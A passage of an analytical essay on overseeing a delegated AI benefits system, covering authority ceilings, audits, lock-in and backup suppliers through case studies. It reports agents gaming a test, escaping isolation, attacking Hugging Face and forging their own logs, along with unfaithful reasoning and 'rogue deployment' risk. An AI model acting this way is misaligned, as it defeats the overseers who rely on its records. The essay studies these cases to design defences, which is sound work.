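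Their alternative has a fixed ceiling, as Shajari's scheme does, and only a new grant from the user can replace it. Below the ceiling, the agent's active authority can shrink at any time but can grow only when specified evidence supports it. If the benefits system's ceiling is 8,000 claims a week, it might begin with 400 and move up to 2,000 and then 8,000 as examiners check its work, but no error rate, however low, would let it exceed 8,000. If the system can produce the qualifying evidence itself, Zhang and Zhang treat the whole ceiling as the only real security limit. A tighter limit needs something the system can't supply, such as an independent evaluation or a person's countersignature.

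The grant also lists the kinds of change that leave it in force. Any other change suspends it before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. A change in the task can matter even when the system stays the same. For example, an AI that moves from drafting refusal letters to sending them can do far more harm.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling if every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent can't influence and that correctly identifies the action's possible effects. They have not measured how well this works in practice, and they acknowledge that choosing the ceiling is difficult, because a high one protects little and a low one interrupts useful work. Their model doesn't specify how many people should agree to a new ceiling, so multi-key approval could be added at that step. The agency could let its examiners decide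 promotions below the ceiling and ask the key holders only when the ceiling itself would be raised, which would keep requests rare enough for the key holders to read properly.

The mandate could add four clauses:

13. Clauses 1 to 5 set the system's ceiling. Raising it takes the signatures of three of five key holders, each appointed by a different body. Weakening clauses 13 to 16 takes four. The vendor may not hold a key or appoint a holder.
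14. Before signing, each holder examines the exact change and the full list of permissions that would result, on equipment that the vendor and the system's managers do not control. Holders do not share a briefing or consult the same AI model, and each reads a separate sample of claims.
15. The agency may make at most two requests a year. It may not resubmit a refused request, in any wording, for six months.
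16. Any one holder may suspend the system's power to refuse claims for 14 days by publishing her reasons. The suspension then lapses unless a second holder confirms it. Restoring the power after a confirmed suspension takes three signatures.

These clauses will come under the most pressure once the agency depends on the system. If ten of the remaining 50 examiners leave in the third year, the other 40 can decide only 1,600 of their 2,000 claims a week. The head of the agency can then truthfully tell the five holders that 400 more people will go without a decision every week unless they raise the system's cap to 8,400, and all five may sign. They could instead raise the cap for six months, on condition that the agency hires ten examiners in that time.

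## Reviewing a delegate that supplies the reviewer's information

The agency now has several sets of reviewers, but the benefits system they review supplies most of their information. Before they sign anything, the five key holders read claim files that the system keeps. The examiners who carry out the annual review will probably draw their sample from the system's list of decided claims. That list omits the claims that lapsed, because the system never decided them, so the examiners could re-decide every claim in their sample without discovering the requests for bank statements.

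### Patrols and alarms

An overseer can look for problems or wait for someone to report them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called these approaches police patrols and fire alarms. On a patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With fire alarms, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, and that scholars had mistaken this preference for neglect.

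Alarms work only for people who know something has gone wrong and can make themselves heard. Banks and Weingast modelled politicians who expect an agency to exploit its superior knowledge and design it accordingly (*The Political Control of Bureaucracies under Asymmetric Information*, 1992). Groups that can tell the politicians how the agency is performing gain influence, so the agency ends up serving organised interests. The 300 people a week whose benefit claims lapse have no organisation, and many may blame themselves for missing a deadline.

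Reports can also be false. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, note that an overseer can watch the delegate directly, ask the delegate, or ask an informed third party. Watching uses up the time that delegation was meant to save, and the delegate or third party may lie. In their model, the overseer can learn from a report only if at least one of four conditions holds: the informant faces a penalty for lying, someone may check the report, the informant wants much the same outcome as the overseer, or an informed party has visibly given something up to act.

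Penalties are better at deterring lies about faults that cost little to admit. Suppose the vendor would pay 2 million if the agency caught it hiding a fault, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. Hiding a fault then costs the vendor 200,000 on average. The head of the agency can believe the vendor when it denies a fault that would cost it less than that to admit, but not when it denies a more expensive one, and the expensive faults are probably the ones she most needs to know about. The average cost of hiding a fault also depends on whether she is willing to impose the penalty. If by the third year she can't replace the vendor and would punish it only half the time, that cost drops to 100,000.

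### Testing reasons instead of results

American courts can review experts' decisions without redoing their work. Under hard look review, a court checks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence supports its decision, but doesn't decide which policy is best. In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a federal agency's decision to scrap a rule requiring either airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency's reason was that carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. The Court sent the decision back because the agency had not explained why it didn't just require airbags, an omission the judges could identify without engineering expertise.

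This method is much weaker when the stated reasons are not the real ones. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court concluded in Department of Commerce v New York (2019) that this reason appeared contrived. Documents from the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The challengers had those documents because a trial judge had ordered the government to hand over more than the record it had compiled for the court.

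An AI system's explanations can be unreliable without any intention to mislead. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. The written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced, mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the model used one.

A hard look at the benefits system would therefore need a record of exactly what information the system had, reasons written at the time of the decision, and a test of whether those reasons made a difference. The agency has an advantage over a court here because it can run the system's decision again, which nobody could do with Ross's. If the stated reason for a refusal is that the claimant's income was 50 over the limit, an examiner can lower the income by 60 in a copy of the file and resubmit it. If the system still refuses, the stated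 reason can't be the whole explanation.

### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees check on its behalf that designs meet its rules, though the manufacturers pay them. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

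Boeing had information about MCAS that the FAA lacked, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2013 Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, partly to avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA, and a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed. In 2016 another employee in that role raised concerns inside Boeing, including about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share this result, and no rule required it to.

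In an audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also concluded that the delegation's structure did not ensure that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA were adequately independent.

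Better information would not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. In an internal survey cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 49% of responding FAA employees believed safety concerns would not be addressed. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

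The full story came out through crash investigators, whistleblowers and a congressional inquiry that obtained about 600,000 pages of records. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even while the FAA was recertifying the plane, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reactions. The committee also reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

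This case suggests that relying on the delegate's paid staff to monitor it for the principal is risky, even when they are competent and worried. It also gives a reason to require delegates to disclose bad test results, since Boeing could withhold one without breaking a rule. Unlike a crash, a lapsed claim in a benefits system does not force an investigation, so the analogy does not extend to how failures are discovered.

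### The court that relied on confessions

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises some American surveillance in secret, usually after hearing only from the government. In 2006 it allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, provided that analysts searched them only for numbers with a reasonable, articulable link to terrorism. The NSA also automatically checked each day's new records against a list of numbers. By January 2009, fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 17,800 numbers on that list met the standard.

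The court could not detect this because it had only the government's descriptions of the programme, which had been inaccurate from the start. The court learned of the violation when the Justice Department reported it, nearly three years after the collection began. The NSA explained that no one there had fully understood how the system worked. In March 2009 Judge Reggie Walton ordered the agency to get the court's approval for each search, except when lives were in immediate danger. He could restrict the programme quickly once he knew of the violation, but he had no way to discover it himself. In 2013 he told the *Washington Post* that the court lacked the capacity to investigate noncompliance.

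Similar disclosures followed. In 2011 Judge John Bates learned that another programme was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The NSA based that estimate on a manual check of about 50,000 sampled items. Bates noted that the government had now disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme three times in under three years. The public learned of these episodes only after Edward Snowden leaked classified documents in 2013. In 2016 the government reported prohibited searches shortly after seeking the court's annual approval. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised the government's lack of candour and did not approve the programme until the following April, after the NSA had given up part of the collection.

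Self-reporting worked to some extent, largely because Justice Department lawyers had a duty to the court and did not run the programmes. The department's inspector general, an outsider with access to the original files, found a different kind of problem. In 2019 he reported 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. He then examined 29 other applications. The FBI could not find supporting files for four of them, and he identified apparent errors or unsupported facts in all the other 25, although the department later judged only a few of these errors material.

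An AI vendor, like the NSA and unlike Boeing, may not have noticed what its system is doing. A duty to report faults would then do little good.

### Investigating OpenAI's agents with OpenAI's logs

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found that they could exchange messages through a shared software repository, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. As with the 737 MAX, the alarm came from outside, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before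 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them six days at its offices, chose the dates to investigate, supplied the records and could redact any non-public information. They took no payment, but their analysis used roughly $400,000 of free access to an OpenAI model. They were free to describe the terms of the investigation, and they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

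The agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later used a simpler and broader search to select another set, and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The investigators substantially revised their report each time they got more data.

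The reviewers also checked whether the larger set of transcripts was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity. If OpenAI had left out a large group of agents, the board would have contained many messages from agents with no transcript. Because OpenAI had supplied both records, the check could not rule out matching gaps, but creating those would have taken far more effort than withholding a few files.

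The agents had tampered with some of the records. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they saw was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A log is therefore weak evidence if the delegate can alter the software that writes it.

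The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so the investigators had direct evidence of why the agents acted as they did. Reviewers may not have such evidence in future, since OpenAI has said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, a later model, became harder to monitor.

### Who lets the reviewer in

The Hugging Face investigation followed an alarm. Earlier in the year, METR had carried out something closer to a patrol, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a similar assurance that no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions without the report saying so. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment",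 in which they would run autonomously without people knowing (METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June). The July attack, four months after the assessment period ended, was the kind of danger METR had identified, but METR had no power to make anyone act on its findings.

The companies took part in both reviews voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers host outside evaluators permanently. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could notice problems that no one had thought to put on a list of seven questions. But she would also get to know the people she was evaluating, as the FAA's managers knew Boeing's. Her independence would depend on who paid her, whether the company could end her access,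 and whether she could publish without its permission.

Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it can't compel a signatory to open its records, as legislation can. A statutory duty to undergo audits, as in Illinois's SB 315, prevents a developer from refusing review but may still let it choose the reviewer. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register helps customers avoid bad auditors but does little to stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

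In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging an AI model's motives.

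### Evidence the delegate can't shape

The benefits agency could have caught the lapsed claims by subtraction. It receives 10,000 claims a week. Examiners decide 2,000 and the system decides 7,700, which leaves 300 unaccounted for. A clerk can do this subtraction, but only if the count of incoming claims comes from a source other than the system, such as the post room. The check works even if the system knows about it, because the system can make the numbers match only by deciding the claims or getting access to the post room's records.

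Logs need the same separation. Copying each entry immediately to a store that accepts additions but no changes would stop the system from rewriting its history. It would not stop the trick that OpenAI's agents used, because their entries were false when first written. It is safer to record each action where it takes effect. For example, the bank can record the payments it makes, and the post room can record the letters it sends.

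Random audits also work well even when the delegate anticipates them, as long as the reviewers choose the claims afterwards, as they do in the annual review. The source of the sample matters more than its size. The 300 lapsed claims are 3.75% of the 8,000 that reach the system each week. If reviewers draw 100 claims at random from the post room's list, they will find about four lapsed claims on average and have a 98% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9625^100). If they draw from the system's list of decisions, they will find none, however many claims they read.

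Audits cost money, and *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (1989) models this trade-off for a legislature when only the agency knows its own costs. Calling claimants is cheaper than re-deciding their claims, and it can reveal what a file leaves out. A claimant might say that she never received the letter, or that her bank wanted a month to produce the statements. But people who didn't answer a letter may not answer the phone either. If only one in five of them did, 100 calls would reach at least one such person about half the time. A capable system could also influence these calls in advance by writing letters that persuade people the delay was their own fault.

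Penalties for omission are the easiest of these remedies to weaken. If a delegate gets better at hiding faults and its chance of getting caught falls from 10% to 1%, the penalty has to rise from 2 million to 20 million to deter the same lies, and the vendor might go bankrupt before paying it. A heavy penalty may also discourage the vendor from looking for faults in its own system. The agency can reduce this problem by charging much less when the vendor reports a fault promptly.

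The mandate could add these clauses:

17. The post room keeps the list of claims received. Each week a clerk compares it with the number of claims decided and publishes any difference. Reviewers draw their samples from this list.
18. The system's logs go immediately to a store that neither the system, its managers nor the vendor can edit. Records of letters and payments come from the post room and the bank.
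19. The vendor must disclose any fault, failed test or internal safety concern, whether or not anyone asks. The penalty for withholding one is 2 million, and the agency waives it if the vendor reports within 14 days of finding out.
20. The national auditor chooses and pays at least one outside reviewer a year. The reviewer may contact claimants, rerun decisions with altered facts, and publish without the consent of the agency or the vendor, leaving out only claimants' personal details and information that would help an attacker.

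Once the agency depends on the system, its head may prefer not to know about the 300 missing claims, because she has no examiners to decide them. Clause 17 therefore requires the clerk to publish the difference instead of reporting it to her.

### Using AI to review AI

Wijk and colleagues had to analyze about 1.2 million message board entries, as well as transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could and deferred to the agents on much of the rest. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but nobody could have read the material in six days.

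GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using a model to investigate copies of itself. They found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made their account too charitable. They did not catch it lying but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

A reviewer weaker than the delegate may be easier to trust but miss more, while another model as strong as the delegate may share its blind spots, as Kohli's nine judges did. In METR's experiments, a monitor's accuracy in spotting an agent pursuing a hidden task depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent (*Progress Report* (2026) for December to February). People who rely on either kind of reviewer also get less practice at reading the evidence themselves, so they become worse at noticing when the AI reviewer is wrong.

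The agency could measure some of this. Suppose examiners secretly add one known fault to each of 50 copies of real claim files and mix them with the files that an AI reviewer reads each month. If the reviewer finds 45 of the faults, it probably misses about one in ten faults of that kind, provided it can't tell the doctored files from the others. Examiners would also need to read a random sample of the files it passed, because they can only plant the kinds of fault they have already thought of.

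## Keeping a replacement available

If reviewers find a serious fault in the benefits system, the head of the agency will need another way to decide 8,000 claims a week. Whether she can get one in time depends on her switching costs, which are the money, time and lost performance involved in replacing one supplier with another. A customer is locked in when these costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

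### How lock-in works

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer set out the standard economic analysis in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). In their simplest case, which shows a pattern they call "bargains-then-ripoffs", suppliers charge low prices to win customers, then charge more once leaving is hard. Suppose running the benefits system costs any vendor 1 million a year, and switching vendors would cost the agency 600,000. In the second year, the incumbent can charge nearly 1.6 million before a rival charging 1 million becomes cheaper. Vendors foresee this profit when they bid for the first year, so competition pushes the opening price down to about 400,000. Over two years the agency pays about 2 million, the same as if switching were free.

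The agency's bill may even out over time, but its power to revoke is still weaker in the second year, because it will put up with any fault that costs it less than 600,000. Lock-in also stops customers from moving to a better supplier, and with AI a better one can appear several times a year.

An agency that changes AI suppliers has to redo work it did for the old one. Many systems search files by converting each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. One model's numbers are generally useless to another, so a new supplier would have to convert the agency's whole archive again. Staff also refine their prompts by trial and error to suit a particular model, then link them into workflows that may break when a different model interprets the prompts differently. They have to learn which mistakes to look for in the new model's work. The new system also has to be recertified,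 and it may still perform worse than the old one. None of this appears on the vendor's invoice, so an agency can become locked in without noticing.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that the extent of this reliance shocked defence leaders.

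The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible.

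The Pentagon replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already illegal, and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. It also worried that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular operation.

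On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and exclude it, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat suggests that the Pentagon badly wanted to keep Claude.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, although its chief executive had already offered to help with the handover. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude in the war.

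In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes the exemption, which covered mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists". Applicants had to submit a plan for managing the risk, and only Davies could give approval. Any similar exemption should have an end date, because units that can keep using a product indefinitely have little reason to develop the alternative they lack.

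### Removing Claude

In March, Michael told a conference that he was "pretty confident" of replacing Claude before the deadline, because the leading models were proving largely interchangeable (Breaking Defense). Contractors were less optimistic. In a Reuters report in Military Times, one said recertifying systems could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

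The same report describes most of the difficulties of switching. Palantir's Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Developers stood to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching the data by hand in Excel. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

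Many people also delayed replacing Claude. Some Pentagon staff were slow because they were still building workflows with it, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to drag out the phase-out in the hope of a settlement. A long notice period gives people time to move their work, but it also encourages them to wait if they think the principal might change its mind.

On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all of Maven's had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including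 in operations against Iran, and said Claude was embedded in Maven (BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline).

These accounts conflict over Maven, and the sources on both sides may have had incomplete information or a stake in the answer. Even if Michael's 90% figure was accurate, the remaining 10% apparently included wartime intelligence work. Staff tend to leave the hardest and most important work until last, so a count of migrated workloads can make a principal look less dependent than it is.

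Michael described a narrower withdrawal on 20 November. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not rule out other uses.

The announced end came just over seven months after Trump's order, and about a month after the 180 days ran out, so Michael's forecast of the timing was closer than Saunders's. Who was right about disruption is less clear. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Another official told Vincent that work he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home took him four hours on government systems, though he mainly blamed restrictions on those systems, such as being unable to build agents.

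Seven months is probably quick for a principal that depends this heavily on a delegate. OpenAI, Google and xAI had comparable models and wanted the work, and the president's order made it hard for anyone to refuse openly. Claude also did nothing to prolong its use. The district court found that a deployed model could not change on its own, and that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down. The case is therefore little evidence about withdrawing authority from a system that resists, or from one with no close rival. The war and the hope of a settlement slowed the work, so technical difficulty doesn't account for all seven months.

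### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and courts reached opposite conclusions about them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

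On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the second statute by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). That statute covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority did not require malicious intent (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority accepted that restrictions trained into Claude could stop the model from doing what the military needed. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views.

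The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, while Lin's ruling still blocks the broader ban (MeriTalk). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing.

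Lin ruled against the government on most points but said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. She objected to penalties that went much further, such as forbidding defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic. A principal that reserves the right to change suppliers without giving a reason is less likely to spend months in court defending its decision.

### Exit terms

Contracts and laws can make switching easier. The EU Data Act, which was adopted in 2023 and has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch. The provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, during which it must help the customer and keep the service running. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months. From January 2027, it generally can't charge for switching.

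The Act probably covers many AI systems that run on a supplier's computers. Customers can take their own inputs and outputs, but not the supplier's trade secrets, so the benefits agency would get its files back without the model that processed them. Some of the duties, including the ban on charges, don't apply to services that are mostly custom-built for one customer. The Act could therefore give less protection to an agency with a heavily adapted system, even though such an agency could lose the most by switching.

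The US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-22 (2025) to protect themselves from lock-in when they buy AI. It called for contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer and transparent pricing. But the memorandum excludes AI in national security systems, so it would not have covered much of the work for which the Pentagon found Claude hardest to replace.

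Exit terms also have to bind the companies that build software around the model, not just the model's supplier. Much of the difficulty at the Pentagon came from software that Palantir had built around Claude, and a promise of help from Anthropic was not enough to rebuild it. The benefits agency should require every contractor to hand over the prompts and workflows it creates. The agency should also own its test claims. Once examiners have decided 3,000 claims to test one model, they can use the same answers to test another, as long as no supplier has seen them.

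### NASA's second supplier

Exit terms help a principal leave a supplier, but the principal still needs a replacement. Multi-sourcing provides one by keeping two or more independent suppliers able to do the same work. After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA could send astronauts to the International Space Station only by buying seats on Russian spacecraft. Russia raised its price from a little over $20 million a seat in the late 2000s to more than $80 million a decade later.

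In 2014 NASA hired two American companies to replace the Russian service, awarding Boeing contracts worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion. Both missed the original target of 2017. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in 2020 and then began regular flights. Boeing did not carry a crew until June 2024, when its Starliner capsule leaked helium and lost several thrusters on the way to the station. NASA sent the capsule back empty, and its two astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March, nine months into a mission planned for about eight days.

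If NASA had hired only one company in 2014, it might well have chosen Boeing, which had far more experience with human spaceflight. The second contract was expensive, but it meant NASA didn't have to know in advance which company would succeed.

A second contract provides a replacement only if the second supplier can do the work. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its capsule, then withdrew the threat within hours. If he had followed through, NASA would have had no other American spacecraft ready to carry crews to the International Space Station.

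Standby capacity is in one way easier to arrange for AI than for spacecraft. A software supplier can copy its model onto more computers, whereas SpaceX has to prepare a capsule from its small reusable fleet for each additional flight. But Boeing and SpaceX used different capsules and rockets, so a faulty thruster on one capsule was no reason to doubt the other. Two AI suppliers may have much more in common, so a fault in one supplier's model could also affect the other's.

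### When both suppliers have the same flaw

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical guidance units so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, which could not handle one unexpectedly large number. The backup failed first, and the main unit failed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch.

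Two AI suppliers can unknowingly repeat this arrangement by building their products on the same model. If the benefits agency's two suppliers used Claude, an order like Trump's would remove both at once. They might also rent computers from the same cloud company and go offline together.

Different models can still share weaknesses. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of openly available models often worked on OpenAI's and Google's models too, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. These models are now old, but the experiment suggests that some pairs of suppliers are much more independent than others.

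Flaws can also pass from one model to another through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. The effect did not appear when the two models started from different base models. A standby trained on the incumbent's outputs might therefore inherit faults that nobody can find by reading the training data, if both started from the same base model.

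Even a small shared risk can make two suppliers much more likely to fail together. Suppose each has a 5% chance of a disabling fault in any year. If the faults are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.25%, or once in 400 years. If a fifth of each supplier's risk comes from a cause they share, the chance rises to about 1.2%, or once in 86 years.

Kohli found that nine models' votes were worth about two independent ones, which suggests that models' errors often overlap, but the agency can measure the overlap on its own claims. Suppose examiners give both suppliers' models the same 3,000 test claims, and each gets 60 wrong. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only one or two of the same claims. If both are wrong on 30, replacing one model with the other would leave half of the original errors. Some overlap is inevitable because some claims are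 hard for any model, but the examiners can read those 30 to see whether the models made the same mistake.

### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose the head of the benefits agency has to switch off the system immediately. With no standby, finding and installing a replacement takes 12 weeks, and the backlog grows by 8,000 claims a week to 96,000. If a second supplier already decides 2,000 of the weekly claims, only 6,000 a week go undecided. If that supplier can take over the rest within three weeks, the backlog reaches at most 18,000.

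After that, the replacement has to handle the backlog as well as new claims. Clause 4 limits it to 8,000 decisions a week, which is just enough to keep up with new claims, so the backlog would never shrink. The table assumes the agency has arranged in advance for a temporary limit of 10,000.

| | No standby | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claims left undecided each week | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Weeks until a replacement takes over | 12 | 3 |
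| Backlog at that point | 96,000 | 18,000 |
| Further weeks to clear it | 48 | 9 |

Without a standby, the disruption lasts 60 weeks instead of 12, and longer still if assessing the replacement takes nine months.

She could avoid the backlog by leaving the old system on until its replacement is ready, as the Pentagon did. At a 2% error rate, the old system would make another 1,920 wrong decisions over 12 weeks. With a second supplier, it would decide only 6,000 claims a week for three more weeks, and would get 360 wrong. But she can leave it on only if the fault is tolerable and the vendor is willing to continue.

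The agency pays for the second supplier every year, whether or not it needs to switch. Adapting the second system to the agency's rules might cost 1.2 million, or 400,000 a year over three years. Reserving enough computing power and support to take over 6,000 more claims a week might cost 500,000 a year. Testing each new model takes 75 weeks of examiners' work, so testing two a year occupies about three of the 50 examiners full-time and adds 300,000 if an examiner costs 2,000 a week. The total is 1.2 million a year, on top of the price of deciding the claims.

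The second supplier keeps 78,000 claims out of the backlog each time the agency has to switch off the first without warning. If this happens once in ten years, the agency pays about 150 per claim, which seems reasonable when a delay can leave someone without rent money. If it happens once in 50 years, the cost is nearly 770 per claim, which is harder to justify. The estimate leaves out any savings from price competition between the suppliers, and the benefit of avoiding faults that the agency might tolerate if it had no alternative.

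Rehiring the 200 examiners who left would give the agency a more independent backup, but it would cost 20.8 million a year. For the price of the second supplier, the agency could keep 11 or 12 more examiners, who could decide about 460 claims a week. The second supplier is much cheaper per claim, but it protects the agency only from losing one vendor. If a court banned automated refusals, or both models had the same fault, the agency would need people to decide claims. It should therefore keep enough examiners to handle at least the most urgent ones, even if it has two suppliers.

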